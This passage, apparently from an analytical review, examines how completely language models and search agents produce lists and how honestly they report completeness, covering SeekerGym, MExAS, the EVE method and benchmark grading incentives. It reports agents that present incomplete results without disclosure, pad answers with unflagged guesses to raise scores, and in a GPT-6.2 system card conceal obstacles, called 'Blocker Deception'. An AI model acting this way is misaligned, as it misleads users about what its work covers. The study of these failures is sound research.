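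AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. Halving every confidence score would leave a method's AUROC unchanged, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong. The results therefore show that SCA is slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not that a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance of being right.

MACE scores confidence in one correct answer, not in a complete list. A model that knew only Io could name it every time with full confidence, while a model that knew all four Galilean moons would have lower agreement among its answers but give a better list. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of broad knowledge, and a developer who filtered out low-agreement answers as unreliable might discard those from the model best able to give a full list.

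### Estimating how many items exist

A model could judge its list better if it knew how many items there should be. The 2023 LM-KBC challenge, a contest in building knowledge bases from language models, included two relations whose answers were counts, the number of children a person has and the number of episodes in a television series. The contest did not also require models to name the children, so it could not show whether a model would use a count to check a list.

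*Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a small test from 2026, asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species belong to various groups of birds. For each group, a model gave three figures, called p10, p50 and p90. The true number should be below the p10 in 10% of cases, below the p50 in 50% and below the p90 in 90%. A narrower range expresses more confidence in the count.

Biologists place species in genera, genera in families and families in orders, so a genus can never have more species than the family that contains it. The author asked the model about each group in a separate session, so it could not see its earlier answers. If it estimated 60 species for a genus and 50 for its family, we would know without an answer key that at least one estimate was wrong.

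There were only two outright contradictions, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test. Some of the weaker models also gave a genus and its family the same size, which is possible in principle because some families have only one genus.

A model that doubled every count would still be consistent, so the author also compared the estimates with the International Ornithological Congress's World Bird List. Claude Sonnet 5 was both consistent and right in 22 of 28 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 19. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the author estimates that it would take more than 3,000 questions to tell the two models apart.

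Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than the other models on groups whose classification is settled. Opus 4.8 did better on disputed ones such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks that ornithologists have been revising. The author did not tell the models which bird list would serve as the key, so a count marked wrong could have matched another list. Some models also gave low counts for groups that include extinct species, though this may have been chance.

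Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was less well calibrated. The author doubts that the models fully understood the three percentiles, even though none put the figures in the wrong order. The author suggests that asking for each percentile separately might give different results.

The test did not ask for species names. A model might correctly estimate that a genus has 50 species but list only 30 and present the list as complete. To find out whether models notice such a gap, researchers would have to ask for the count and the list together and compare them.

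## Search agents: how much they find and what they say about it

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine or run programs on a set of files, read the results and choose its next step, until it decides to answer. Unlike a model that answers from memory, which has no record of which parts of its memory it has searched, an agent has a record of the queries it tried and the documents it opened. This should help it judge how complete its list is. Some researchers have asked models directly how complete their lists are, and others have looked at what agents say about completeness without being asked.

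### Estimating how much of an article is missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses whole documents as answer sets. An agent receives the topic and abstract of a Wikipedia article, or of a survey paper on machine learning, and must find all the document's passages by sending queries. A search tool scores how similar each passage is in meaning to the query and returns those that score above 0.65. The agent can send 100 queries, ten at a time, and its recall is the share of passages it finds. The 120 Wikipedia articles have 46 passages on average, and the 80 surveys have 103.

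Of the six models, GPT-oss-20b had the highest recall on Wikipedia, at 42.5%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest on the surveys, at 29.2%. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The search tool also accounts for some of the misses. One example query was for the acceleration time and weight of the Maserati MC12, a sports car. The passage with the acceleration figures scored 0.697, so a cutoff of 0.70 would have hidden it even from an agent that searched for exactly the right thing.

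Recall depended much more on the document than on the model. On Wikipedia, differences between documents explained 71% of the variation in recall, and the choice of model explained 2%. GPT-oss-20b found 68% of the passages in articles about cars but 18% in biomedical articles, so its average recall would be a poor estimate for either subject.

Kim and colleagues tested whether models can estimate recall for a particular document. They gave each model the topic, the abstract and a random selection of the document's passages. They told it how many passages were in the selection but not how many were in the document. The model then estimated, from 0 to 1, what fraction of the document it had been given.

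The researchers scored the estimates with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that does only as well as guessing the average gets 0. Four of the six models had negative scores on both kinds of document, so their estimates were worse than guessing the average. GPT-oss-120b was the best, with 0.43 on Wikipedia and 0.45 on the surveys. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the worst. Its score of −1.55 on Wikipedia means its squared errors were about two and a half times as large as those from guessing the average.

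All six models tended to overestimate their recall when they had very few of the passages. Some of this is hard to avoid, because an estimate cannot go below zero and uncertain guesses that lean towards the average will be too high when recall is low. But leaning towards the average does not explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated collections as nearly complete when they contained very little. Qwen3-235B recognised nearly complete collections but overestimated half-finished ones. GPT-4o-mini rarely gave a high estimate, even when it had almost the entire article. The overestimates at low recall matter most in practice, because the agents' real searches usually ended with less than half of the passages.

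Estimates of how much a real search has found could be even less accurate. A random selection leaves gaps throughout, so an article about a car might skip from the third engine to the fifth, and a careful reader would notice. An agent is more likely to miss a whole subject, such as the car's racing record, because it never searched for it, and nothing in its collection would point to the gap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their selections may differ from real searches, and they did not test the models on the passages that the agents had found.

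### What an estimate of 100% guarantees

Kim and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from cases with known answers, to turn each estimate into an interval that contains the true recall 90% of the time. They measured the gap between estimated and true recall for half of the selections and used the 90th percentile of these gaps as the half-width of the interval. The smallest half-width on Wikipedia was 0.378, for GPT-oss-120b.

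If GPT-oss-120b estimates that it has half of an article, the interval runs from 12% to 88%. If it estimates that it has everything, the lower end is

1.00 − 0.378 = 0.622

So even when the best of the six models reports that nothing is missing, it is only guaranteed to have found at least 62% of the passages. The table gives the same calculation for the other five.

| Model | R² on Wikipedia | Half-width | Recall guaranteed by an estimate of 100% |
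|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.378 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.462 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | 0.514 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | 0.560 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | 0.573 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | 0.742 | 26% |

The selections ranged fairly evenly from nearly nothing to the whole document, so always answering "50%" would be within about 45 points in 90% of cases. Only GPT-oss-120b clearly improved on that. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the interval around any estimate between 26% and 74% includes every possible recall from 0 to 100%, so the user learns nothing from it.

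Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop once the lower end of its interval reaches a level chosen by the user. With a half-width of 0.378, the lower end can never exceed 62%. If a user wanted at least 80%, the agent would therefore use all its queries on every document. The researchers did not test the rule in live searches.

A one-sided bound could be tighter. The interval for an estimate of 100% extends to an impossible 138%, and a user deciding whether to stop searching needs only the lower end. A developer could calibrate on how far each estimate exceeds the true recall, counting underestimates as negative, instead of on the absolute gap. The new margin can't be larger than 0.378, because every overestimate of more than 0.378 is also an absolute gap of more than 0.378. If large errors were equally common in both directions, only 5% of estimates would be too high by more than 0.378,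 so a smaller margin would be enough for a 90% guarantee. The improvement would be slight for a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose large errors seem to be mostly overestimates.

Like other conformal guarantees, either kind of bound holds only on average, not specifically for the selections that a model rates as 100% complete.

### Stopping too early and too late

Unlike the agents in SeekerGym, which had a fixed number of queries, agents in ordinary use must decide when to stop searching, and they can stop too early. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, describes a search tool with a documented limit of five results. When a search returns five calendar events, the model treats them as the full list and answers. Reaching the limit is a clear hint that there may be more events, and the model could have narrowed the search to check.

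Gupta and colleagues use web research tasks with no such fixed limit and sort each answer into one of four classes. The table gives the January 2026 results for three systems. The share of incomplete lists is 100% minus the shares of the other three classes.

| Class | Gemini Deep Research Agent | GPT-5 Pro | o3 Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct item and nothing else | 66% | 65% | 44% |
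| Some correct items, but not all | 14% | 13% | 24% |
| Every correct item, plus wrong ones | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| No correct item | 10% | 14% | 20% |

Gupta and colleagues associate the second class with agents that stop early or miss obscure items, and the third with "hedging", in which an agent pads its list with guesses. For example, an agent asked for the planets might include Pluto. Padding may mean the agent is unsure whether its list is complete, but it hides that doubt from the reader by mixing guesses with well-supported items.

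The scores are based only on the final lists, so they don't distinguish an agent that stopped too soon from one that searched thoroughly and failed. An agent also gets no credit for being honest about what it missed. One question asked which major US airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found that the figures were in an Excel file, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent hit the same problem, searched elsewhere and gave a partly correct answer. The Gemini agent's answer scores higher, even though GPT-5 Pro told the reader exactly what was missing and where to find it.

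The best F1 in January was 81.9%, by the Gemini agent. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached 95.0% on the tasks by Gupta and colleagues, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. Even an average F1 that high doesn't show how many lists are complete. A list with nine of ten correct items and no wrong ones has an F1 of 94.7%, so an average of 95% could come from a model that misses one item in ten on nearly every list, or from one that is perfect on 95% of tasks and scores near zero on the rest. Readers would need different warnings from these two models.

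Agents can also search for too long. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, followed seven research agents step by step on three collections of questions. The share of relevant documents found typically rose during the first few steps and then levelled off, but the agents kept searching. In one example, the answer was available after eight steps, but the agent stopped only after 23. Later searches increasingly returned documents that the agent had already seen. Soudani and colleagues attribute this to agents' poor awareness of what they have gathered and difficulty moving on to new lines of search.

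Stopping when results become familiar would save time but would not ensure a complete list. Familiar results show only that the agent's current kind of query no longer returns new ones, much as ten overlapping lists from one model show only what that model tends to produce. When Kim and colleagues kept an agent's full search history in its prompt, instead of only the distinct passages it had found, the agents' queries soon became repetitive, and the recall of GPT-oss-20b on Wikipedia fell from 42.5% to 30.2%.

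### Searching a closed collection

On the open web, nobody knows how many documents an agent has left unread. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents ten closed collections from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. Every document has a label, and about 5% of each collection is relevant to the question. A typical task is to find all the medical papers that report kidney injury as a reaction to a drug.

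The test used three recent models. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for letting a model write and run code, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The agents had no internet access and had to write their answers to a file. Each agent searched ten random halves of every collection, for a total of 100 runs per agent. The table gives the average recall.

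| What the agent had to find | Documents to search | GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6-Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that their passage contradicts | 145,478 | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Court passages that misstate what a cited case decided | 25,290 | 24% | 34% | 34% |
| Legal passages with a hidden citation of one of four cases | 30,068 | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| Claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes | 25,252 | 55% | 60% | 86% |
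| Programs that an online judge rejected | 3,054 | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Claims that a set of articles does not support | 3,624 | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| Papers that report one of five drug reactions | 3,554 | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Trial results with a significant decrease | 4,081 | 78% | 86% | 97% |
| Contract clauses of four types | 4,153 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Clinical notes with a medical error | 2,338 | 96% | 96% | 97% |
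| **Average** | | **62.8%** | **69.6%** | **81.9%** |

Zhang and colleagues also gave each agent samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, to check whether the documents were hard to judge. On these samples, all three agents had recall of about 93% and F1 of 93–94%, compared with F1 of 56–64% in the full task. The researchers treat this gap of about 30 points as a measure of how hard the search is.

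The fall in recall supports that conclusion, but the fall in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the small samples, the agents wrongly picked roughly 5–7% of the irrelevant documents. Suppose an agent read an entire collection with the same error rates. With only 5% of the documents relevant, its wrong picks would be about as numerous as its right ones or more so, its precision would be 40–50%, and its F1 would be 57–65%. That is almost exactly what the agents scored. (Some of the wrong picks were also right. When another model reviewed 1,000 of them, it blamed 58.5% on errors in the original labels. The answer keys therefore have gaps, which makes the recall figures approximate too.)

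As the collection grew from a tenth of the documents to all of them, recall fell from 80% to 48% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84% to 53% for GPT-6-Astra, the two Codex agents. Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84% to 81%.

### What the agents read

The difference comes from how the agents searched. The Codex agents usually looked at a small sample of documents, wrote a program with rules for picking out relevant ones, and refined the rules after looking at some of the matches. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a collection a model had seen by checking the agent's tool output for word sequences unique to each document. When GPT-6.1-Sol searched all 290,956 statements for contradictions, 98.9% of the documents never appeared in that output. The rules still found 1,523 contradictions in documents the model had not seen, but total recall was only 18%.

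The rules missed errors that reading might have caught. GPT-6-Astra screened claims by checking whether their words appeared in the evidence. One claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, but both numbers were in the evidence, so the claim passed. GPT-6.1-Sol looked for faulty programs by running them on the sample tests in each problem. Of the 305 programs that the judges had rejected, 221 passed those tests and failed only on hidden ones, and GPT-6.1-Sol missed 197 of these.

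The agents did not read more as the collections grew. GPT-6.1-Sol saw most of the text of 4,510 statements when it searched a quarter of that collection, but of only 1,338 when it searched all of it.

Opus 5.5 usually divided the reading among dozens of copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. These copies saw most of the text of 79% of the documents, while Opus itself saw that much of only 1%. This explains why its recall hardly depended on the size of the collection. But searching one half-size sample of all ten collections cost $317 with Opus 5.5, compared with $173 with GPT-6-Astra and $36 with GPT-6.1-Sol.

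A much simpler method did nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna, a weaker and cheaper model, read every document in batches of up to 20. Its recall was 80.8%, only 1.1 points below that of Opus 5.5, and it cost $29. It made more false picks, with a precision of 43.5% compared with 60.9% for Opus, although a stronger model could check its list afterwards. (The researchers ran this method only once per collection.)

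Another advantage of reading everything is that the program can detect when it has finished and truthfully report that it has checked all the documents. But almost a fifth of the relevant ones were missing from its lists because the model read them and misjudged them. This was clearest with the court passages, where Opus's helpers saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, yet its recall was 34%. A statement that an agent has read every document may therefore be true and still give a reader too much confidence in the list.

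Agents also pad their lists with items they are unsure about. When Opus 5.5 searched the full set of statements, its helpers marked 11,727 as contradictions and another 5,161 as possible ones. Opus checked 30 of the possible ones, judged about 23 to be real contradictions, and added all 5,161 to its answer. Only 26% of them were correct according to the answer key. Adding them raised recall from 68% to 80% but lowered precision from 67.5% to 54.9%. Opus had the information to mark the doubtful cases in its answer file but did not do so.

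### What the agents disclosed

The agents were not asked how complete their lists were. Zhang and colleagues examined the final message of each of the 300 runs on half-size collections to see whether the agents mentioned this anyway. The researchers counted a message as an admission if the agent said that the results might be incomplete or that some documents remained unchecked. They counted it as a caveat if the agent mentioned only a limitation of the method, such as keyword filtering or sampling.

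| Agent | Admission | Caveat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

None of the 200 Codex runs found every relevant document, but in 184 of them the agent never acknowledged that its search was not exhaustive. The agents had the information they needed to do so, since they could count the files in the collection and had written the rules that decided which ones to display.

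A reader who has told an agent to find every relevant document is especially likely to assume that a list given without comment is complete. The agents said nothing false by leaving out a comment, though, and they had done what the prompt asked. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model or the program it runs in, because the researchers did not run Opus 5.5 in Codex or the GPT models in Claude Code.

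### Whether the warnings tracked recall

An agent that warns about every list will usually be right, since few lists are complete, but its warnings don't help a reader tell a good list from a bad one. Warnings can do that only if they are more common when recall is low.

The Codex agents were, to some extent, more likely to admit that their lists were incomplete when they had missed more. Of the 16 admissions, 14 concerned the contradicted statements, where recall was lowest, and two concerned the claims refuted by Wikipedia evidence. In one message, the agent reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. If the runs with an admission had the usual recall for their collection, they found about 28% of the relevant documents on average, compared with about 70% for the other runs. An admission from one of these agents was therefore a strong sign that it had missed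 many relevant documents.

The absence of an admission, however, was little evidence that a list was complete. The agents made no admission in any of the 20 runs on the court passages, although they found only 24–34% of the relevant ones. They had read about 3% of the documents in that collection, about the same share as for the contradicted statements, where they made an admission in 14 of 20 runs. So neither low recall nor reading a small share of the documents was enough to produce a warning. The number of documents may have mattered more, because the collection of statements is almost five times as large as the next largest.

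The share of documents read would not have been a reliable basis for a warning anyway. For the papers on drug reactions, the Codex agents saw most of the text of only about 0.1% of the documents, but they found about 75% of the relevant ones, probably because a paper about kidney injury tends to contain the words "kidney injury". An agent that reported the share it had read as its recall would have understated its recall by a factor of several hundred.

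Opus 5.5 gave some kind of caution in 99 of 100 runs, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the presence of one. The 72 outright admissions could be more informative if they were concentrated in the worst runs, but Zhang and colleagues do not break them down by collection. At least two of them must have come from collections where Opus normally found nearly everything, because three collections had an average recall above 95% and the other seven, at ten runs each, account for only 70 runs. Even if the other 70 admissions all came from those seven collections, a reader could not tell from an admission alone whether a few documents were missing or most of them.

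A message can contain information that these categories don't record. After searching all 6,109 programs, Opus 5.5 listed 501 as rejected and wrote that the true number was probably somewhat higher, because it had likely missed some subtle bugs. It had indeed missed 11, but the total it suggested was far too high. The judges had rejected only 305 programs and had accepted 207 of the 501 it listed.

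A message about the clinical notes rested on better evidence. Opus had two separate groups of helpers read all 2,338 notes. The first group flagged 241 and the second flagged 195, of which 174 were the same. Its final message used this overlap to conclude that a few more errors could remain among the notes it had called correct. The Lincoln–Petersen formula, which estimates a total from the overlap of two samples, gives a similar result:

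241 × 195 / 174 ≈ 270

The two groups had flagged 262 different notes, so the formula gives an estimate of about eight missed. After further checks, Opus listed 172 notes and had missed three real errors, according to the answer key, so "a few more" was about right. The overlap did not help with fabrications, because the two groups made many of the same mistakes. Both had flagged 71 of the 85 notes that Opus listed wrongly.

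The agents gave all these warnings in their final messages. The prompt had asked for the answer in a separate file containing only document identifiers, so a program that read only the file would not receive the warnings.

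## Ways for a model to report how complete its list is

Most of the agents that searched closed collections either said nothing about completeness or attached a caution to nearly every list. A model can be more informative than that. Suppose it names only seven of Brazil's ten neighbours (Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela). The table shows five statements it could add.

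| Form | Statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This list may be incomplete." | Almost nothing |
| Completeness assertion for one part | "All of Brazil's Spanish-speaking neighbours are on this list." | A missing Spanish-speaking neighbour |
| Total with its source | "The atlas gives Brazil ten neighbours." | A different number in the atlas |
| Estimated recall | "This list probably has 60–90% of Brazil's neighbours." | Nothing about this list alone, but such ranges could be wrong too often |
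| Account of checks | "I checked the nine Spanish-speaking countries of South America on a map, and no others." | A check that the model did not do, or an extra one that it did |

All five could be true of this list, but they require different knowledge and are of very different use to a reader.

### The general warning

A model can warn that its list of Brazil's neighbours may be incomplete without knowing anything about Brazil. The warning also keeps readers from assuming, as they usually would, that Brazil has no other neighbours. If a model cannot judge its own recall, this may be the only honest statement it can make about completeness, and it is better than an invented percentage.

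If a model warns that every list may be incomplete, the warning doesn't help a reader tell which lists are. Suppose that 70 of the model's 100 lists are incomplete. If all 100 carry the warning, a list with the warning has a 70% chance of being incomplete, the same as any list from the model. If the model instead gives the same warning on 63 of the 70 incomplete lists and 6 of the 30 complete ones, a list with the warning has a 91% chance of being incomplete (63 of 69), and a list without it has a 23% chance (7 of 31).

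The constant warning still has some value, because many readers do not know that 70% of the lists are incomplete, and it alerts them to the possibility. A company could instead put a single notice in the interface and have the model warn only about the lists that need it. But the notice is lost when people copy a list into an email or spreadsheet. Even readers who see a warning may underestimate how much is missing, as the students with the incomplete fault trees did.

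### More specific statements

To claim that it has named every Spanish-speaking neighbour of Brazil, a model needs a full set of candidates, here the nine Spanish-speaking countries in South America, and must judge each one correctly. Models are generally better at judging candidates than at producing a list, so this claim is better supported than a claim to have named all of Brazil's neighbours. The reader also learns that any missing neighbour must be one where Spanish is not the main language. But a model may choose the part of the list that is easiest to check, even if the reader needs another part. For example, a complete list of Spanish-speaking neighbours doesn't help someone planning to drive from Suriname to Brazil.

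To give a total, the model must know how many items there are and what the source counted. A source that leaves out French Guiana, for example, would list nine neighbours for Brazil instead of ten. The test with groups of birds showed that models do not always know totals, so it matters that the reader can look the number up.

The total and the partial assertion are more useful together. Suppose a model correctly names seven of Brazil's neighbours, gives the total as ten, and says that the list includes every Spanish-speaking one. The reader can then work out that three are missing and that none of them is Spanish-speaking, which is probably enough to find their names within a minute.

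An estimated recall of 60–90% for a list of seven correct names implies a total of 8 to 11, so one to four neighbours are missing. A single list can't show that the model chose its range badly, so a developer has to collect many ranges and count how often they contain the true recall. The evidence so far is discouraging, because even the best model in SeekerGym needed a margin of 38 percentage points on either side of its estimate. A range of 60–90% from a model that nobody has tested on similar questions is therefore little better than a guess, though readers may mistake it for a measurement.

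A model's report of what it checked is the easiest kind of statement to verify, at least for a search agent, because someone can compare it with the agent's log. A model that answers from memory has no such log, and its account of which countries it considered may be no more reliable than the list itself.

The account does not give the list's recall, because the share of documents read predicted recall poorly in MExAS. But the reader can see from it where to continue the search. The example above, for instance, shows that nobody has checked Guyana.

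### Giving the statement a better basis

A model can also compile the list in a way that gives it more to report about completeness. It can state the rule for membership before listing the members, for example that Brazil borders every country and territory on the South American mainland except Chile and Ecuador. Even the smallest model in the word-list experiment could write an almost perfect rule for words that it listed very badly.

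Readers can also check a stated rule. Someone who knows the continent would notice at once if the rule failed to exclude Ecuador. But that mistake would also add a false item to the list, and a rule that is too narrow would just as systematically leave out true ones. Many questions, such as the one about lighthouse keepers, have no usable rule.

Another option is to ask several times and merge the answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* tests this with a method called EVE ("extraction, validation, enumeration"). The paper applies it to a form of safety analysis that starts from a list of a system's sensors, controllers and actuators (parts such as motors and valves that act on the physical world). The tests used 100 patents for technical systems and four models that have since been superseded: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max.

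EVE first uses up to four separate prompts to request the complete list, each approaching the patent from a different angle. For sensors, one prompt looks for explicit mentions, another works from the system's interfaces, and others ask what its functions would require or trace its control loops. The program merges the answers, then asks up to four validation questions about each candidate, such as whether it is a real physical sensor and whether it duplicates another candidate. It keeps a candidate if at least half of the votes are in favour. The table gives averages for the four models.

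| Steps | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Two prompts, merged | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Three prompts, merged | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Four prompts, merged | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Two prompts and two validation questions | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Four prompts and four validation questions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Merging four answers raised recall by 26 percentage points, but five out of six names on the merged list were wrong. Validation removed most of the wrong names, but also about an eighth of the right ones. The full method still beat a single prompt, and the paper reports relative gains of 24% in recall, 29% in precision and 31% in F1. It also cites a peak recall of 92% alongside a precision of about 74%, but the recall was measured before validation and the precision after it, and no version of the method achieved both.

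Two prompts with two validation questions did about as well as four prompts with four questions. The smaller setup needs far fewer questions, because the merged list from four prompts is roughly five times as long as the true list and every candidate on it needs its own validation questions.

The paper argues that omissions should fall exponentially with the number of prompts. If each prompt finds a given part with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *M* prompts finds it is

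1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

With *p* = 0.656, the average recall for one prompt, the formula predicts a recall of 0.88 for two prompts, exactly as observed. For four prompts it predicts 0.986, but the observed recall was 0.92, so the prompts missed more than five times as many parts as predicted. Some parts are apparently hard to find whichever prompt is used. A model that used this formula to report its recall would have been accurate after two prompts but would have overstated its recall after four.

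The overlap between answers could support an estimate too. On these averages, if a patent has 100 parts, one prompt finds 66 of them and two together find 88, so the two answers share 44. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives

66 × 66 / 44 = 99

This estimate is very close to the true total and would let the model report a recall of about 89% for the merged list (88 of 99). However, the calculation uses only the correct names, and two-thirds of the names on the list were wrong. The model would have to validate the names first, and validation also introduces errors.

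Many of the wrong names were duplicates rather than inventions. "Front radar", "obstacle detection sensor" and "LiDAR unit" can all refer to one part of a car. When asked out of context whether two such names mean the same thing, models tend to answer no, so EVE has the model judge whether they refer to the same part in that particular patent, though even this does not always work. Duplicates can make an incomplete list look complete. If a patent has ten sensors and a list gives seven of them under ten names, the list's length matches the total even though three sensors are missing.

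### Letting a program enumerate the cases

EVE's last step is structured enumeration. The safety analysis considers four ways in which each part can fail: it doesn't act when needed, acts when not needed, acts by the wrong amount, or acts at the wrong time. A failure can start in an actuator, in a controller that drives an actuator, or in a sensor that feeds a controller. With *S* sensors, *C* controllers and *A* actuators, the number of cases is

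4 × (*A* + *C* × *A* + *S* × *C* × *A*)

The paper's example is a self-driving car with three sensors, one controller and three actuators, which gives 4 × (3 + 3 + 9) = 60 cases. A simple program can generate all 60, and a model then assesses whether each is plausible.

When the models wrote the analysis in one go, they described only about four cases per patent, even though the prompt asked for all of them. With enumeration, three of the models averaged between 78 and 87 cases and Qwen averaged 220, but nobody checked how many of these were real hazards. The paper attributes Qwen's high figure to a more complete list of parts. But Qwen's recall was only about 10% higher than Gemini's. That should produce roughly a third more cases, and Qwen produced almost three times as many as Gemini. Wrong or duplicate parts may account for some of the remaining difference.

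The program generates every case only for the parts it is given. If the model misses one of the car's three sensors, the program generates 48 of the 60 cases. If it misses one of the three actuators, the program generates 40. If it invents a fourth sensor, the program adds 12 false cases. The model can therefore honestly claim completeness only for the parts it listed, for example "These are all the cases for the seven parts listed above". This is still useful because checking seven parts against a patent is much easier than looking for gaps among 60 cases.

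Going through a fixed pool one candidate at a time has a similar advantage, since a program can guarantee that the model checks every candidate. But when the pool is large, even a low error rate adds many wrong names, as happened when GPT-6-Luna read every document in MExAS. A second check would remove most of them if its errors were independent of the first check's, but a model that checks its own work often repeats its mistakes, as Opus 5.5's two groups of helpers did with the clinical notes.

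### What grading rewards

Models will not use any of these methods regularly if developers optimise for tests that don't score the result. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

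Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. They also point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search fails.

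Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the prompt. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to build such targets into the established benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucination carries little weight when all the prominent ones reward guessing.

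This argument is about how an ideal test-taker would behave, so it does not measure how much of what models fabricate is due to grading. Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, before benchmarks have any influence. But grading does create the incentive, and developers can change it with little effort.

Their examples mostly have one right answer. For lists, the usual score is F1, which rewards guessing in a slightly different way. If *T* of the *L* names on a list are right and there are *N* true items, then

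F1 = 2*T* / (*L* + *N*)

Adding one more name with probability *p* of being right changes the expected score to 2(*T* + *p*) / (*L* + *N* + 1), which is an improvement whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. For the list of seven neighbours of Brazil, F1 is 14/17, or 0.82, so adding any name with more than a 41% chance of being right raises the expected score. At an F1 of 36.5%, GPT-5.4's average on ListQA, the threshold is only about 18%. A model that maximises F1 will therefore pad its lists, and it will add less likely names when the list is worse.

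F1 also gives no credit for an honest completeness estimate. A model that presents the seven names as complete gets 0.82, and so does one that adds that three are missing. The following score, which is only an illustration, would distinguish them:

score = F1 − (stated recall − true recall)²

The true recall is 0.70, so the results for the seven names are as follows.

| Stated recall | Amount subtracted | Score |
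|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.73 |

A model that is unsure of its recall minimizes its average penalty by stating the recall it expects on average. For example, if it assigns equal probability to a recall of 50% and 100%, stating 75% gives a penalty of 0.0625, while stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.125. A model also can't do well by giving a very short list whose recall it can state exactly. The one-item list "Argentina", with a stated recall of 10%, would get no penalty for its estimate but has an F1 of only 0.18.

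The subtraction ranges from small for a good list to large for a bad one. Human graders found that GPT-5.4 listed 37% of the right answers on ListQA. If it had claimed full recall every time, it would have lost at least 0.40 on average, more than its F1 score.

The illustrative score does little to discourage padding. That would require a separate penalty for wrong names, perhaps the one that Kalai and colleagues propose. The score also requires a full answer key. If the key omits a correct name, a model that includes the name and correctly judges its list to be complete could lose points.

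For a question with one right answer, F1 and recall are both 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the score becomes correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. In 2025, Damani and others used this score as a training reward. It improved the models' calibration without making them less accurate, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. No published study appears to have trained models in the same way to estimate the recall of their lists. The results for single answers make it worth trying, but the method may not work for lists. A model can learn to be less sure of an answer that it finds doubtful, but estimating recall depends on items that it may never have encountered.

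### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if that information would materially change the user's understanding. It also tells the model to be open about instructions it has not fully carried out, and to express uncertainty when this should affect what the user does.

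In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty and for honesty about what Claude did and didn't do. Claude should not pass off a watered-down result as its best or create a false impression through technically true statements. An incomplete list given without comment can create the false impression that it is complete.

Both sets of rules depend on what the model knows. If an agent is asked to find every relevant document in a collection and has read only 3% of it, the user would want to know that, and leaving it out seems contrary to both sets of rules. A model that sincerely but wrongly believes its list is complete has not withheld anything, so neither company's rules would make it give a warning unless better calibration led it to doubt the list.

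Models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

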